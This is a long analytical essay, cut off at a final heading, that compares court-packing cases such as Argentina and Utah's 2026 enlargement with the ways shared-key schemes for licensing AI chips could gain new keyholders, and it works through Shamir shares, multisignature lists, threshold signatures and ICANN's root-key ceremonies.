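Hardly anybody regards the Security Council's enlargement as capture, and some enlargements of courts may be justified too. Kosař and Šipulová, borrowing their terms from the law of war, argue that a government must have a just cause for changing a court's membership and must make the change in an acceptable way. They recognise five just causes and set stricter conditions where they see more danger of abuse.

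| Cause | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| A transition to democracy | The government must act while the transition is recent |
| Corruption throughout the judiciary | Removal should target judges under reasonable suspicion |
| Earlier illegitimate packing | The response must be prompt and proportionate |
| An unrepresentative court | Support from several parties, a referendum or (international) experts |
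| An inefficient court | The same support |

The second part of the test concerns methods. Kosař and Šipulová rule out violence and abusive dismissals whatever the cause, and allow harsh measures such as vetting judges only for the strongest causes. Even a just cause does not excuse a method that breaks the constitution or international law.

The first two causes are poor reasons to add seats, because doing so leaves compromised judges in office. Albania instead vetted its judges for corruption, and five of the nine members of its Constitutional Court lost their posts and three others resigned. In practice, the case for adding seats depends on the other three causes, which are repair, representation and workload.

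Daly uses five criteria instead of a sequence of tests:

- **Democratic context:** whether the country is becoming more or less democratic.
- **Purpose:** whether reformers have fully explained their aim and why the case is exceptional.
- **Alternatives:** whether a less controversial reform would achieve the same aim.
- **Process:** whether the reform is open, includes people outside the governing party and allows enough time.
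- **Repetition:** whether opponents are likely to retaliate when they return to power.

Braver, in *Court-Packing and Democratic Context*, considers the first of these perhaps the most important. He thinks packing is very unlikely to be legitimate in an authoritarian state or in a secure democracy, so Daly's criteria matter mainly for countries in between. But people in those countries often disagree about which way their country is heading. In *The Ius ad Bellum and Ius in Bello of Court-Packing*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, Kosař and Šipulová object that observers can usually identify democratic decay or recovery only in hindsight. They also warn of double standards if only governments with approved democratic credentials may enlarge an overloaded court.

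Turkey shows why it is unreliable to judge an enlargement by its results. Daly reports that by July 2014 the country's enlarged Constitutional Court had found violations of individual rights in 165 judgments, most of them about fair trials. An observer that summer could have called the enlargement a success. Two years later, after the failed coup, the court approved the removal of two of its own members. Kosař and Šipulová therefore assess a plan before it takes effect, without considering how the new judges behave.

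Turkey is also a difficult case for their own conditions. They cite its 2010 referendum as an example of the validation needed when an institution is enlarged for workload or representation. But voters had to accept or reject twenty-six amendments together, many of them popular limits on the army's power or new rights for citizens. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters wanted more judges. Support from opposition parties would have been better evidence, because those parties had the most to lose from a captured court.

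Neither test would be easy to enforce. In *The Challenges of ‘Good’ Court-Packing*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, Daly agrees with the legal scholar Mark Tushnet that an assessment with so many factors does not belong in a constitution. The legislators who want the new seats would therefore apply the test to themselves, and voters and foreign bodies could criticise them afterwards. A requirement of opposition votes is cruder, but it is easy to check whether a bill has met it.

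### More judges for more work

Extra judges can speed up a court that divides its cases among panels, since a new panel can hear cases while the others are sitting. Kosař and Šipulová cite the Irish Court of Appeal, which was enlarged in 2019 in response to long delays.

Hughes's reply to Roosevelt remains the best objection to enlarging a court to clear a backlog when every judge hears every case. More clerks or lower-court judges would help without changing the majority. Even where a court sits in panels, a real backlog doesn't explain why the government in office should fill all the new seats at once.

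A government can answer this last point by enlarging the court slowly. The EU's General Court, which hears many of the cases that companies and individuals bring against EU institutions, grew slowly enough that the politicians behind the change had left office by the end. It went from one judge per member state to two, so no government's share of the seats grew and nobody could have used the enlargement to take control.

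Yet Kosař and Šipulová report that the workload argument for it was controversial within the EU's Court of Justice, and they suggest that the extra judges were perhaps unnecessary because the caseload was falling. The EU may therefore have spent money on judges it did not need, though without risking capture. Waste and capture are separate problems, since a government can also capture a court that really does have too much work.

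Delay also has drawbacks. A litigant who has already waited five years gains little from a judge who arrives five years later, and Kosař and Šipulová concede that delaying the effect of an enlargement may sometimes be unacceptable. Urgent cases could go to temporary judges or to a panel that cannot hear constitutional disputes.

Delaying new seats also protects a court only if a new government takes power. Fidesz governed Hungary for sixteen years, long enough to fill seats that a law had postponed until after the next election, or the one after that. Dividing the appointments between government and opposition would have been a better safeguard there, because it does not depend on the government losing an election.

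### Seats for people left out

The argument from representation is strongest when a body's membership reflects a population or set of states that has since changed. The Security Council's six elected seats dated from when the UN had 51 members. Kosař and Šipulová cite South Africa and Rwanda as countries where racial or ethnic exclusion could justify rebalancing the courts. They also mention the representation of regions, religions and women on the bench.

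However, people disagree about how far a court should resemble the society around it, so governments can pick whichever imbalance suits them to justify adding judges. Political opinion is the most awkward case, because a court that mirrored the last election would need new members after the next one and would be a poor check on the government that won. Governments can often correct a lack of women or minority judges by filling ordinary vacancies differently, though this may take decades when judges serve for life.

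The Security Council avoided much of this difficulty because the General Assembly allotted the elected seats to regions, including five for Africa and Asia, and continued to elect the members who filled them. The countries that proposed the enlargement could not choose all the new members. If a president says that a court needs more judges from a neglected region and then picks them alone, the court may gain both regional balance and a majority loyal to the president.

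### Repairing an earlier packing

A party that inherits a packed court may argue that it must add seats to restore what its opponents took. Otherwise those who broke the rules keep their majority for as long as their judges serve. Kosař and Šipulová accept this argument if the response is proportionate, which they call a "paired effect".

In their American example, they say that adding one justice would be a proportionate response if Amy Coney Barrett's appointment was illegitimate packing. They would allow two if the Senate's refusal in 2016 to vote on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee, also counts. One new Democratic appointee would have changed the six-to-three Republican majority of 2021 to six to four, and two would have made it six to five. The bill for thirteen justices would have produced a seven-to-six Democratic majority, so it went beyond a proportionate response even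 if both grievances count.

The parties dispute whether there was a first offence, though, and the one that wants to retaliate usually decides. In Poland in 2015, a parliament led by the Civic Platform party elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, two of them for seats that would become vacant only after the coming election. The Tribunal found those two elections unconstitutional and the other three valid. The new governing party, Law and Justice, used its justified complaint about the two seats as an excuse to fill all five.

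Dixon, in *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective*, thinks this danger outweighs the benefits in the United States. Would-be authoritarians can copy the language of democratic repair and stage the consultations that Daly recommends. She also doubts that declaring an enlargement a one-off would help much, because the next government need not honour it.

Daly replies that other reforms may be unavailable, and that a credible threat to pack can bring opponents to a compromise. Both points have some force. But the threat works only if opponents believe the government would carry it out, and that belief gives them a reason to prepare their own enlargement.

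### Argentina's court, from five to nine and back

Argentina has gone through this cycle more often than most countries. Kosař and Šipulová give the following sequence for its Supreme Court, although they date the second change to 1958 in their text and 1957 in their table.

| Year | Leader | Change in seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Juan Perón | 8 to 5 |
| 1958 | Arturo Frondizi | 5 to 7 |
| 1966 | Juan Carlos Onganía, after a coup | 7 to 5 |
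| 1990 | Carlos Menem | 5 to 9 |
| 2006 | Néstor Kirchner | 9 to 5 |

Argentina's court did not grow with every round, unlike the US Supreme Court in the simulation by Chilton, Epps and colleagues, because Argentine leaders could also cut seats or force judges out. Daly lists purges in 1946, 1955, 1966, 1973 and 1976, the last of which removed every judge.

After Argentina's military dictatorship ended in 1983, all its remaining justices resigned when it became public that the new president, Raúl Alfonsín, planned to remove them. He replaced them with respected jurists who sometimes ruled against him. During an economic crisis, for example, they refused to let the government cut pensions without congressional approval. This is probably the strongest case for replacing a court's members, since the old justices owed their posts to a dictatorship.

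Daly nevertheless criticises Alfonsín's method. Congress could have impeached the justices openly and explained why the occasion was exceptional. By relying on informal pressure, Alfonsín repeated an old practice, and Menem exploited it when he asked why he should be the only president in fifty years without a court of his own. Daly concedes that Menem might have packed the court anyway. This seems likely after five purges in four decades, and a more formal procedure in 1983 would have done little to stop a president with the votes to pass a law.

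Menem's enlarged court reversed much of what its predecessor had decided. It again gave laws made under military rule the same status as laws passed by elected legislators, and it allowed the president wide emergency powers over the economy. It even took one finished judgment, in a case against the central bank, out of the official register and substituted another that favoured the government.

Kirchner pressed Congress to impeach Menem's appointees, and they were gone by the end of 2004. He also accepted limits on his choice of justices and gave up two nominations when the court shrank to five. This is the clearest sign that a government wanted to end the cycle, because Kirchner passed up votes he could have had on the court.

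Daly also describes damage to precedent that outlasts any one majority. When judges know that the next government may replace them, they have less reason to build on earlier rulings, and lawyers have less reason to rely on them. In 1990 the court upheld a drastic emergency economic measure. During the crisis of 2001–02 it struck down similarly extreme measures, including a freeze on bank accounts, without trying to distinguish the earlier case.

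### Utah's two new justices

Utah enlarged its supreme court from five justices to seven in 2026. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, signed the bill on 31 January, a day after it passed the state House by 57 votes to 18. No US state had enlarged its supreme court since 2016, according to Deseret News (2026). Utah's constitution allows an ordinary majority of the legislature to change the number of justices by statute, as long as the change does not remove a sitting justice.

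KUER's *2 more justices* (2026) reported that lawmakers passed the bill in nine working days and that it took effect immediately because more than two-thirds of each chamber had voted for it. The Daily Utah Chronicle (2026) gives 6 May as the effective date, but KUER's account is more convincing because it explains why the law could start early.

Republican leaders denied packing the court, arguing that Utah's population and caseload had grown and that states of similar size have seven justices, as Kiowa County Press' *Utah Legislature passes bill to expand Utah Supreme Court* reported. The bill also added two judges to the Court of Appeals and three to the district courts. KSL's *Gov. Cox signs bill adding justices Utah Supreme Court* put the cost at $6.5 million, which lawmakers had yet to approve.

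Critics pointed to the timing. According to AP, the legislature had asked the court the week before to overturn a redistricting ruling that gave Democrats a strong chance of winning one of Utah's four congressional seats, all held by Republicans. ACLU of Utah's *SB134 (Court Amendments)* (2026) listed abortion and public unions as other subjects on which the court had recently ruled against the legislature. AP also reported that the state's judiciary had not asked for more justices and legal experts thought a larger bench could be less efficient.

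The Utah State Bar, the lawyers' professional body, opposed the new Supreme Court seats but supported the new judges on the lower courts. This is strong evidence against the workload argument, because the Bar's members would benefit from faster courts. Seven justices is a normal number for a state of Utah's size, but that doesn't show that five had too much work.

The seats could still matter less than either side expected. The two new justices can turn a three-to-two defeat for the legislature into a four-to-three win if both side with it, but it still loses four to three if four of the five older justices vote against it. Newser's *Utah Expands Its Supreme Court* (2026) noted that Cox will have appointed five of the seven justices once he fills both seats. Cox, a Republican, had therefore already appointed three of the older five, and Republican lawmakers still suffered their recent defeats.

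The enlargement fails Kosař and Šipulová's conditions for a workload reform because Democrats united against it, there was no referendum, and the bar association objected. It does better on Daly's criterion of repetition, but only because Democrats are unlikely to control Utah soon enough to retaliate. Postponing the seats until after the 2028 election for governor would have been only a modest safeguard, because Republicans have won every election for governor since 1984. The legislature could have tested its workload argument more directly by adding the lower-court judges first and waiting to see whether the Supreme Court still needed help.

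## How a shared-key scheme for AI compute gains a new holder

Adding seats to a court, a senate or a company board requires a law, an amendment or a resolution, which leaves a record. A shared-key scheme may gain a keyholder without any formal act, and whether anyone else would notice depends on how the scheme divides its keys.

### Chips that wait for several signatures

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and some researchers want those chips to run the largest jobs only if several parties approve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sketched a shared "start switch" for risky training runs. Modified chips would begin work only once all the parties, which might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, had cryptographically signed the job. The precedent was the permissive action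 link, a lock on nuclear weapons that more than one authorised person must help to open.

Sastry and colleagues called the shared-key idea speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. The scheme would stop a single actor from starting a dangerous run, but it would also give every party with a veto great power over technical progress. Those parties would need to know enough about a run to judge its risk, and developers would not want to reveal their secrets to them.

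Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, included the same mechanism in the third phase of a proposed treaty on advanced chips. All parties would have to approve a job, which Belfield called "akin to distributing a veto". The requirement would also discourage smuggling, because a smuggled chip would be useless without the approvals.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general device. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could block certain work unless it had received a licence, a signed permission that usually has a time limit. The licence might need the signature of any one of a set of governments, a majority of them or all of them.

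In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found no prototype of multiparty control over training runs. Ansari rated this mechanism "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and listed four open problems: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, how much delay the approvals would add, and how to choose the signatories. Because the scheme has no rule for choosing its first key holders, it also has no rule for adding a new one.

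The underlying hardware is a little further along. Ansari rated the guarantee processor one grade higher, as needing research and development, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also described it as conceptual. Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimated in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier, counting from when a manufacturer started work. Modifying existing parts might take two to four years if integration went smoothly.

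The cryptography, by contrast, is already in commercial use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, reports that companies use shared signing keys to hold cryptocurrency for clients. The obstacles are therefore mostly the chips and the politics. Whoever builds the scheme must still choose among three main cryptographic designs, each of which admits a new holder in a different way.

### Shares as points on a curve

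The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known way of dividing a secret in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. A dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a curve that has the value 5 at x = 0:

f(x) = 5 + 2x + x²

The dealer then gives each holder one point on the curve.

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
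| Share, f(x) | 8 | 13 | 20 | 29 | 40 |

The highest power in the formula is x², so the curve has degree 2, and three points are enough to fix it. Two points are not enough, because curves of degree 2 can pass through both and still have any value at x = 0. In general, a threshold of m requires a curve of degree m − 1. The number of holders, n, appears nowhere in the formula. It is simply the number of points the dealer has handed out. (Real schemes use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that fewer than m shares reveal nothing.)

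Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret from their shares of 8, 13 and 20. The shares rise by 5 and then by 7, and on a curve of degree 2 these steps always change by the same amount, here 2. The step before 5 is therefore 3, so the secret is 8 − 3 = 5. The same three holders can also compute a valid share for a sixth holder by adding the next steps, 9, 11 and 13, which gives 29, 40 and then 53.

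Any three holders can therefore admit a sixth without telling the other two. A dealer who kept the curve can do it alone.

Three holders who can together issue a share could already use the secret, so the new share gives them no extra power immediately, but it matters later. Suppose holders 2 and 3 agree once to help holder 1 issue shares to two of holder 1's allies. From then on, holder 1 and the two allies can act without holders 2 and 3. The formula for a fixed threshold applies here too, since with a threshold of three and one friendly holder, adding two more friendly holders is enough.

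As on a court, a fixed threshold that first requires unanimity stops requiring it when the body grows. If the dealer creates three shares with a threshold of three and a fourth is added later, any three of the four holders can act, so the original holders lose their vetoes. The original holders could create the fourth share only if all three cooperated, but a dealer who has the curve could create it without them.

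Shamir's method also requires the holders to reassemble the whole secret on one computer each time they use it. Whoever controls that computer can copy the secret and then use it without any shares.

### A list of permitted keys

In the second design, a listed multisignature, each holder has a separate private key. The chip stores the required number of signatures and the matching public keys, which can check signatures but not create them.

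Petrie and Aarne give a short program for approving updates to the guarantee processor's own software. The program counts valid signatures, ignoring repeats and any from signers who are not on the list, and accepts the update once it has counted enough. It never counts the names on the list, so adding one leaves the threshold unchanged unless the same update also changes it. A two-thirds rule would require the program to recalculate the threshold from the length of the list.

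The program also counts entries on the list, not independent people, so a government that controlled three listed keys would have three votes. The published version would count the same key twice if it appeared under two names. A finished product could easily fix that, but no program can detect whether two different keys belong to allies.

Whoever can update the list of key holders controls n, the number of holders. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can change both who may approve later updates and how many approvals are required. They suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting settings within a fixed range. Whether the number of holders is as well protected as the holders themselves would then depend largely on which of these two rules covered changes to the list.

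*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) starts from a stricter rule for international agreements. A small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign every change, and the manufacturer would install their public keys when assembling the device. A new approver would need the consent of every existing one and would then have a veto too. Smaller states could form a bloc and share one approver's place.

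Aarne and Petrie also consider a rule that k of n votes are enough to approve a change, but they doubt that major states would accept it without enough votes to block one. Otherwise the other voters could, for example, agree to slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. Aarne and Petrie put the number needed to block at n − k, which is one too few. With nine votes and a threshold of six, a state with three votes leaves the other six able to act, so it needs four. If someone then adds a tenth vote and the threshold stays at six, the state needs five, so it loses the veto it had bargained for.

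A new list takes effect only on chips that have installed it. If the chips need a new licence every three months, as in one of Petrie and Aarne's examples, an owner could put off an update for that long. In the meantime, only the updated chips would accept the new holder's signature.

### One public key for the whole group

The third design, a threshold signature, uses a single public key. The holders have shares of the matching private key, and any m of them can sign together. No party ever reconstructs the key, unlike in Shamir's original method, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains. The signature passes the same check as one made by a single person with one key, which hides the group.

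The shares are usually points on a curve, as in Shamir's secret sharing, so any m holders (the number needed to sign) can calculate a share for a new holder. The chip needs no update because it still checks signatures against the same public key, and a signature doesn't show how many holders there are.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip that could work this way. It would contain thousands of small circuits, each of which would stop an essential part of the chip unless it had recently received a valid licence. The manufacturer would hardwire the public key or keys into the circuits. Petrie suggests that using the private keys should require several independent parties to cooperate, but the choice of parties is outside the paper's scope.

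Whether new holders can be added depends on where approvals are counted. If each circuit held one public key and the parties combined their shares elsewhere, they could add holders at any time. If the manufacturer instead hardwired nine keys and a rule requiring five signatures, nobody could add, remove or replace a holder on chips already in use, even after a key was stolen.

| | Shamir's shares | Listed multisignature | Threshold signature |
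|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip checks | The recovered secret | Signatures from a stored list | One signature against one public key |
| Who can add a holder | Any m holders, or a dealer who kept the curve | Whoever can update the list | Any m holders, or a dealer who kept the curve |
| Threshold after an addition | Same number | Same number, unless the update changes it | Same number |
| Does the chip's memory change? | No | Yes | No |
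| How to remove a holder | Destroy old shares or replace the secret | Delete the key from every chip's list | Destroy old shares or replace the key |

The designs can also be combined. A bloc of small states that holds one key on a list could divide that key among its members. Outsiders could then count the blocs but not the members within them.

Of the three, only a listed multisignature makes an enlargement visible on the chip. Opponents of Chávez's new seats or Roosevelt's plan could read the bill, but if three holders in a three-of-five scheme created a sixth share, the other two might never learn of it, and proving that no such share existed would be hard. Petrie and Aarne point out a similar problem with updates: although a signature proves that someone signed, showing that nobody did would probably require evidence from every device containing the private key.

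### Why removing a holder is harder

The law often makes it harder for a legislature to remove judges than to add them, and removing a holder of a shared secret is difficult for a mathematical reason. The fifth holder's share, 40, stays on the curve even if the others no longer recognise that holder, and it will still work with any two other shares from the same set. The group can ask the holder to destroy the share, but it is only a number, and nobody can prove that no copy remains.

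Two people with copies of the same share count only once towards the threshold, but a copy lets the second person act in the holder's place. A backup of the entire private key is more dangerous, because whoever controls it can act alone. Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different places, since chips that need licences would stop working for good if every copy of the key were lost. The people who guard those backups need as much scrutiny as the official holders.

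Removing a holder looks easier with a list, because an update can delete their key, but the old list still works on any chip that has not installed the update. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, each version of the software expires, perhaps after three months, but if the approvers can't all agree on a new version, some fraction of them can extend the old one. If one signature were enough, a single approver could keep the old version running, and the removed holder's key would still work. Requiring a majority would make this harder, but it would also let a majority threaten to shut down everyone's chips by withholding an extension.

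The most reliable remedy is to replace the key, which makes all the old shares useless at once. Every chip must then receive the new public key, which is impossible if the key is hardwired. In that case, any group that still had m old shares could keep issuing licences for as long as the chips lasted.

### Issuing a share without revealing the others

Holders 1, 2 and 3 could create the sixth share by showing one another their numbers, but each of them would then know the secret. A safer protocol lets each holder calculate a separate contribution. For a new share at x = 6, the standard formula multiplies the three shares by 6, −15 and 10:

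6 × 8 − 15 × 13 + 10 × 20 = 48 − 195 + 200 = 53

The multipliers are public, so a newcomer who received 48, −195 and 200 could work out each holder's share. The holders therefore disguise their contributions with random numbers that add up to zero. If they add 30, −50 and 20, they send 78, −245 and 220. These still add up to 53, so the newcomer learns the total but nothing else.

A dishonest holder could send a wrong number and leave the newcomer with a useless share. Many protocols guard against this by publishing a disguised version of each number in the curve's formula, so that anyone can check a share. A curve with a threshold of three has three such numbers, so publishing them reveals m, but still not n.

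Holders can also do without a dealer. In distributed key generation, each holder creates a random curve and sends each of the others a different point on it. Everyone adds up the points they receive, and the totals lie on a combined curve that no single person has seen. Since there is no dealer who could add holders alone, adding one takes any m holders acting together.

### Refreshing the shares

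In 1995 Amir Herzberg and colleagues described proactive secret sharing, a way to replace every share without changing the secret. The holders jointly create a random curve that equals zero at x = 0 and add it to the old curve.

Suppose the group wants to drop holder 5, and the random curve is x + 2x². The combined curve is 5 + 3x + 3x², so the secret is still 5.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
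| Old share | 8 | 13 | 20 | 29 | 40 |
| New share | 11 | 23 | 41 | 65 | none |

If holder 5 now combines its old share, 40, with the new shares of holders 1 and 2, the result is about −4 instead of the secret, 5. But if holders 1 and 2 have kept their old shares, 8 and 13, the three can still recover the secret. To prevent this, at least three of the four remaining holders must delete their old shares, and they have to trust one another to do it.

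A related method, resharing, passes the secret to a different group with a different threshold. Each old holder splits their share among the new group, and the new holders combine the pieces they receive. Any m of the old holders can do this, so they can change m as well as n. A lower threshold takes effect as soon as they issue the new shares. Raising the threshold from three to four also depends on deleting the old shares, because any three people who still have them can act as before.

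The next refresh would also shut out someone with a secretly issued sixth share, provided that enough old shares were gone and no participant passed on a new one. This would work even if the honest holders did not know that the sixth share existed. Regular refreshing is therefore a sensible precaution even when nobody has left, but it does not stop a group of m holders who want the extra member, because they can issue a new share each time.

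### The holders of the internet's root key

The domain name system translates internet names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures leads back to one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, has managed this key since 2010 with the help of outside volunteers.

ICANN has 21 places for these volunteers, whom it calls trusted community representatives. Seven serve at a secure site in California and seven at another in Virginia, and at least three of a site's seven must take part before the equipment there can sign anything. The other seven hold parts of a key that protects the backups, and any five of them could help restore the system after a disaster. The volunteers come from outside both ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone file. ICANN normally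 holds the signing ceremonies four times a year and publishes video and records of them.

As with a threshold signature, the computers that rely on the root key check one public key and cannot tell how many people are behind it. ICANN's published practice statement sets the number of holders, and the operator's own policy committee maintains that statement. ICANN also chooses new representatives from among those who apply. ICANN could therefore change the number of holders without changing the software that relies on the key. The main protection against abuse is that outsiders attend, watch and audit the ceremonies.

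Replacing one of the fourteen representatives who attend the signings is fairly simple because their smart cards stay in safe deposit boxes at the site, and each representative keeps a metal key to a box. If someone leaves, ICANN can change the lock or issue new cards without changing the root key. The seven backup holders take their cards away, so ICANN depends more on getting those cards back.

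In April 2020, the pandemic kept most representatives from travelling, so several sent their box keys to ICANN, whose staff opened the boxes while the representatives watched online. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, to put off the next ceremony. The rule of three was met, but for that day one organisation's employees had all the keys they needed. The representatives had agreed to this and were able to watch, which was a better safeguard than the rule of three alone.

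A compute scheme would be harder to run in this way. The representatives confirm that ICANN is following a known procedure, and they don't judge whether a signature is a good idea. Governments holding keys to AI chips would decide whether a rival's training run could go ahead, so they would have much stronger reasons to want allies among the holders. The pace could also be a problem. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which is far too short for quarterly ceremonies, and automatic signing would leave people little chance to refuse. Ceremonies would be better suited to approving individual training runs. In 2024 Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each.

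A widely used key can also be slow to replace. ICANN replaced the root key for the first time in October 2018, after delaying the change by a year because it feared that too many computers had not yet picked up the new key. It scheduled the second replacement for October 2026.

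## Does the number of keyholders need the same protection as the holders?

A treaty on AI chips could forbid removing keyholders but still let a simple majority of governments add new ones. A government with a few allies among the holders would then not need to remove the others if it could persuade a majority to add enough allies to outvote them.

Proposals for shared control of compute discuss how many signatures a decision should need, but few ask how hard it should be to change the number of holders. Ansari found that proposals to share the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions had not gone beyond the concept. The case for protecting n is therefore an inference from what happened to courts, senates and boards, and from the arithmetic of keys:

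1. A scheme makes its holders hard to remove so that nobody can use the key without the agreement of holders they do not control.
2. Adding enough allied holders has the same effect as replacing independent holders with allies.
3. A safeguard is only as strong as the easiest way round it.
4. Changing the number of holders should therefore be at least as hard as removing one.

### Three allies among nine holders

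Suppose any five of nine holders can license a large training run. One government controls three of them, and the other six are independent of it and of one another. To get a licence, the government must persuade two of the six.

Suppose an actor controls three of nine keyholders and can add more. If the rule stays at five signatures, each ally it adds means it needs one fewer independent signature, so two additions give it control with five of eleven holders. If the rule requires a majority of all holders, it needs four additions, which give it seven of thirteen.

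| Change | Signatures needed | Allies | Can the allies sign alone? | Can the independent holders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 9 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Two allies replace independent holders | 5 of 9 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Two allies join, fixed threshold | 5 of 11 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Three allies join, majority rule | 7 of 12 | 6 | No | No |
| Four allies join, majority rule | 7 of 13 | 7 | Yes | No |

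Adding keyholders weakens the scheme unless the threshold also rises, even if nobody packs the group. Suppose one in three of the original nine holders is a government ally, and the group grows to fifteen with the same proportion of allies. The government then has five allies instead of three, which is enough to sign alone under the old threshold.

### When the keys order a shutdown

The holders might also use their keys to order chips to stop. The government would then try to prevent the others from signing such an order. At the start, the six independent holders can order a shutdown with one signature to spare. After the four additions under majority rule, they need seven signatures and have six, so the government can keep its own chips running. Three additions would be enough, since a majority of twelve is also seven.

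If the threshold stays fixed at five, the independent holders can order a shutdown no matter how many allies join. But after two additions the allies can order one too, and could switch off a rival's data centres.

Many of the proposed chips would instead stop by default when a licence runs out. Holders who want a shutdown then only have to refuse to sign a renewal, and the government's allies cannot block the shutdown unless there are enough of them to sign alone.

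The arrangement most exposed to added members is one that Petrie and colleagues mention, in which a licence from any one government in a group is enough to keep chips running. Aarne and Petrie see an advantage in it, because no state could disable a user's chips unless all the others agreed. For the same reason, one friendly government added to the group could keep a user's chips running indefinitely.

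### Independent of whom?

The argument applies only where keyholders are supposed to check one another or the people who appoint them. A company may instead divide a key so that it survives a single theft or fire, and for that purpose all the holders can work for the same owner.

In an international scheme, states would choose their own signers and tell them what to do. Aarne and Petrie consider giving a state several votes and dividing them among independent representatives, but expect states to make their representatives vote as a bloc. Secure terms of office for individual signers would then achieve little. The agreement should instead protect each state's place in the scheme, and limit both how many keys one state controls and how many there are in total.

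Even this would not keep the holders independent of one another. If two of the six independent states later allied with the government, it would have its five signatures without adding or replacing a holder. In Turkey an alliance on the judicial council broke up after three years. Alliances can form just as unexpectedly, and no rule about n can prevent them from forming.

### Does adding equal replacing?

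If decisions require approval from a fixed number of holders, adding an ally helps the government as much as replacing an independent holder with an ally. Under majority rule, adding two allies has the same effect as one replacement. A government that cannot replace anyone may be willing to make the extra appointments.

Under unanimity, adding allies never lets them outvote anyone, but it gives each new holder a veto. Aarne and Petrie favour requiring a small group of "approvers" to agree unanimously before the rules on chips can change. They point out that a new restriction then needs the consent of the approver most willing to take risks. The larger the group, the more risk-tolerant that approver will generally be. Enlarging the group can therefore make new restrictions harder to pass even if every newcomer is honest.

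Their design also has a lower threshold for keeping old rules in force, because a majority of the approvers might be able to extend software that is about to expire. With three approvers, an extension takes two. Suppose one of the three brings in two allies:

- It now has three of five votes, so it can extend the old rules for as long as it likes while vetoing new ones.
- The other two can no longer extend anything without it, so it can also threaten to let everyone's chips lock down.

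The original approvers could refuse to admit the allies, but they might not see the danger because they would keep their vetoes over new rules. Aarne and Petrie don't describe this problem; the example is an inference from their design.

Adding keyholders may also differ from replacing them because people can see an enlargement coming and resist it, as Roosevelt's own party did in 1937. Perhaps the number of keyholders could therefore have weaker formal protection. This argument is fair if the keys are on a list that everyone can read, but not if the holders have shares of a single key, because a few of them can create new shares in secret.

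To stop an approver from signing two conflicting updates, Aarne and Petrie propose keeping its private key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs. This could also partly address secret approvals, because a gap in the numbers might expose an unpublished update that added names to the list. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and the numbering would not show how many people shared the approver's key.

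### The easiest way round

South Africa's government got around a two-thirds rule by restructuring the Senate, and the judges in *Collins* allowed it. A government can use a weak rule to get around a strong one in this way, but only if it controls every step, because a new seat doesn't help it until an ally fills it.

Adding a seat and filling it should be compared with removing a holder and filling the vacancy. If the same people fill new seats and vacancies, creating a seat should be at least as hard as removing a holder, but a somewhat easier rule may be safe if an independent body fills the new seats.

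Protecting n can also fail because another rule is easier to change. With the number fixed at nine, a government with three allies has several other ways to win:

- **The threshold.** Lowering it from five to three lets the allies sign alone.
- **Vacancies.** If two independent holders leave and the government chooses their successors, it has five of nine.
- **The list on the chip.** A treaty may name nine holders, but a chip that checks signatures against a stored list will accept any five valid ones. If an update adds two names, the chip works on a five-of-eleven rule whatever the treaty states.

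A government that can delay appointments may also be able to shift control without adding seats. If the rule is a majority of holders in office, and four independent holders leave and are not replaced, the three allies become a majority of the remaining five. If the rule is a fixed five signatures, once two independent holders leave, the remaining four need an ally's signature to order a shutdown.

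A holder who cannot be reached has the same effect as an empty seat. Leaving silent holders out of the count keeps decisions from stalling, but it would let a government win a majority by cutting four independent holders off from the network on the day of a vote. A time limit that changes the count is a rule about n, even if it appears in a technical manual, and needs the same protection.

### Lost keys

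The usual argument for keeping n flexible is that people lose keys. In November 2025 this happened to the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts in cryptography. According to a BBC report reposted by SoylentNews, the association could not open the results of its leadership election because it needed all three trustees' parts of the key and one trustee had permanently lost theirs. It had to run the election again.

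It replaced the trustee and changed the rule so that any two of the three could open the results. It therefore dealt with the problem by lowering m rather than raising n. The drawback is that two trustees can now use the key without the third.

A scheme that requires m of n keys does not need to change either number after a loss if the gap between them is wide enough. A five-of-nine scheme, for example, can lose four keys and still work. The Paypers' *TOPPAN, BitGo trial decentralised key management* describes a trial that ran from August to October 2026, in which a client and two companies each held a key to digital assets. When the companies tested the loss of one key, the other two could still transfer the assets.

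Lost keys are a reason to have spare holders and a quick way to replace a key, but not a reason to make enlargement easy. If a holder reports a key lost and receives a new one while the old one stays on the list, that holder has two votes, so the update that adds the new key should also delete the old one.

### New members and permanent incumbents

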